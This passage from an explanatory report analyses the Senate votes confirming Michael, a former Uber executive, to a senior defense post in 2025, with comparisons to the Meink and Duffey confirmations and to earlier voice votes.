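Warren also had little leverage. When Shyu made her commitments in July 2021, Democrats controlled an evenly divided Senate and could not easily lose a vote. In 2025 Republicans held 53 seats and could confirm Michael without Warren's vote. Democratic pressure had still occasionally worked on Trump's nominees. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., for example, amended his ethics agreement in January 2025, before becoming health secretary, according to Warren's office.

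### The confirmation vote

After the committee recommended approval, the full Senate voted 53 to 43 on 14 May to end debate on Michael's nomination, then confirmed him the same day by 54 to 43, according to the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2025).

The Senate ended debate with 53 votes in favor and confirmed Michael with 54. Republicans held 53 seats, so they could have supplied every vote to end debate, but at least one member of the Democratic caucus must have voted to confirm him, and more than one if any Republican was absent or opposed. The confirmation vote was still close to a party-line vote.

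Two nominees who appeared beside Michael at the hearing received very different levels of support. Meink was confirmed as Air Force secretary by 74 votes to 25, according to the Senate Republican Leader's *President Trump's Senate-Confirmed Civilian Nominations*. At least 21 of those votes came from the Democratic caucus, so many Democrats were willing to support a Trump nominee for a senior defense job. Duffey was confirmed as head of acquisition by only 51 to 46, according to the U.S. Senate list of 2025 votes. He had his own history with Democrats because he had helped hold up military aid to Ukraine in 2019 as a White House budget official.

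The 43 senators who voted against Michael could have objected to his record at Uber, his investments, his lack of technical training or the administration's cuts, so their votes can't be taken as a judgment on Uber or his investments alone. The Senate had confirmed earlier holders of the post, Michael Griffin in 2018 and Shyu in 2021, by voice vote, which it uses when nobody insists on recording names. That contrast is also hard to interpret, because by 2025 Democrats were insisting on recorded votes for nearly all of Trump's civilian nominees, and Michael would probably have faced one whatever his record.
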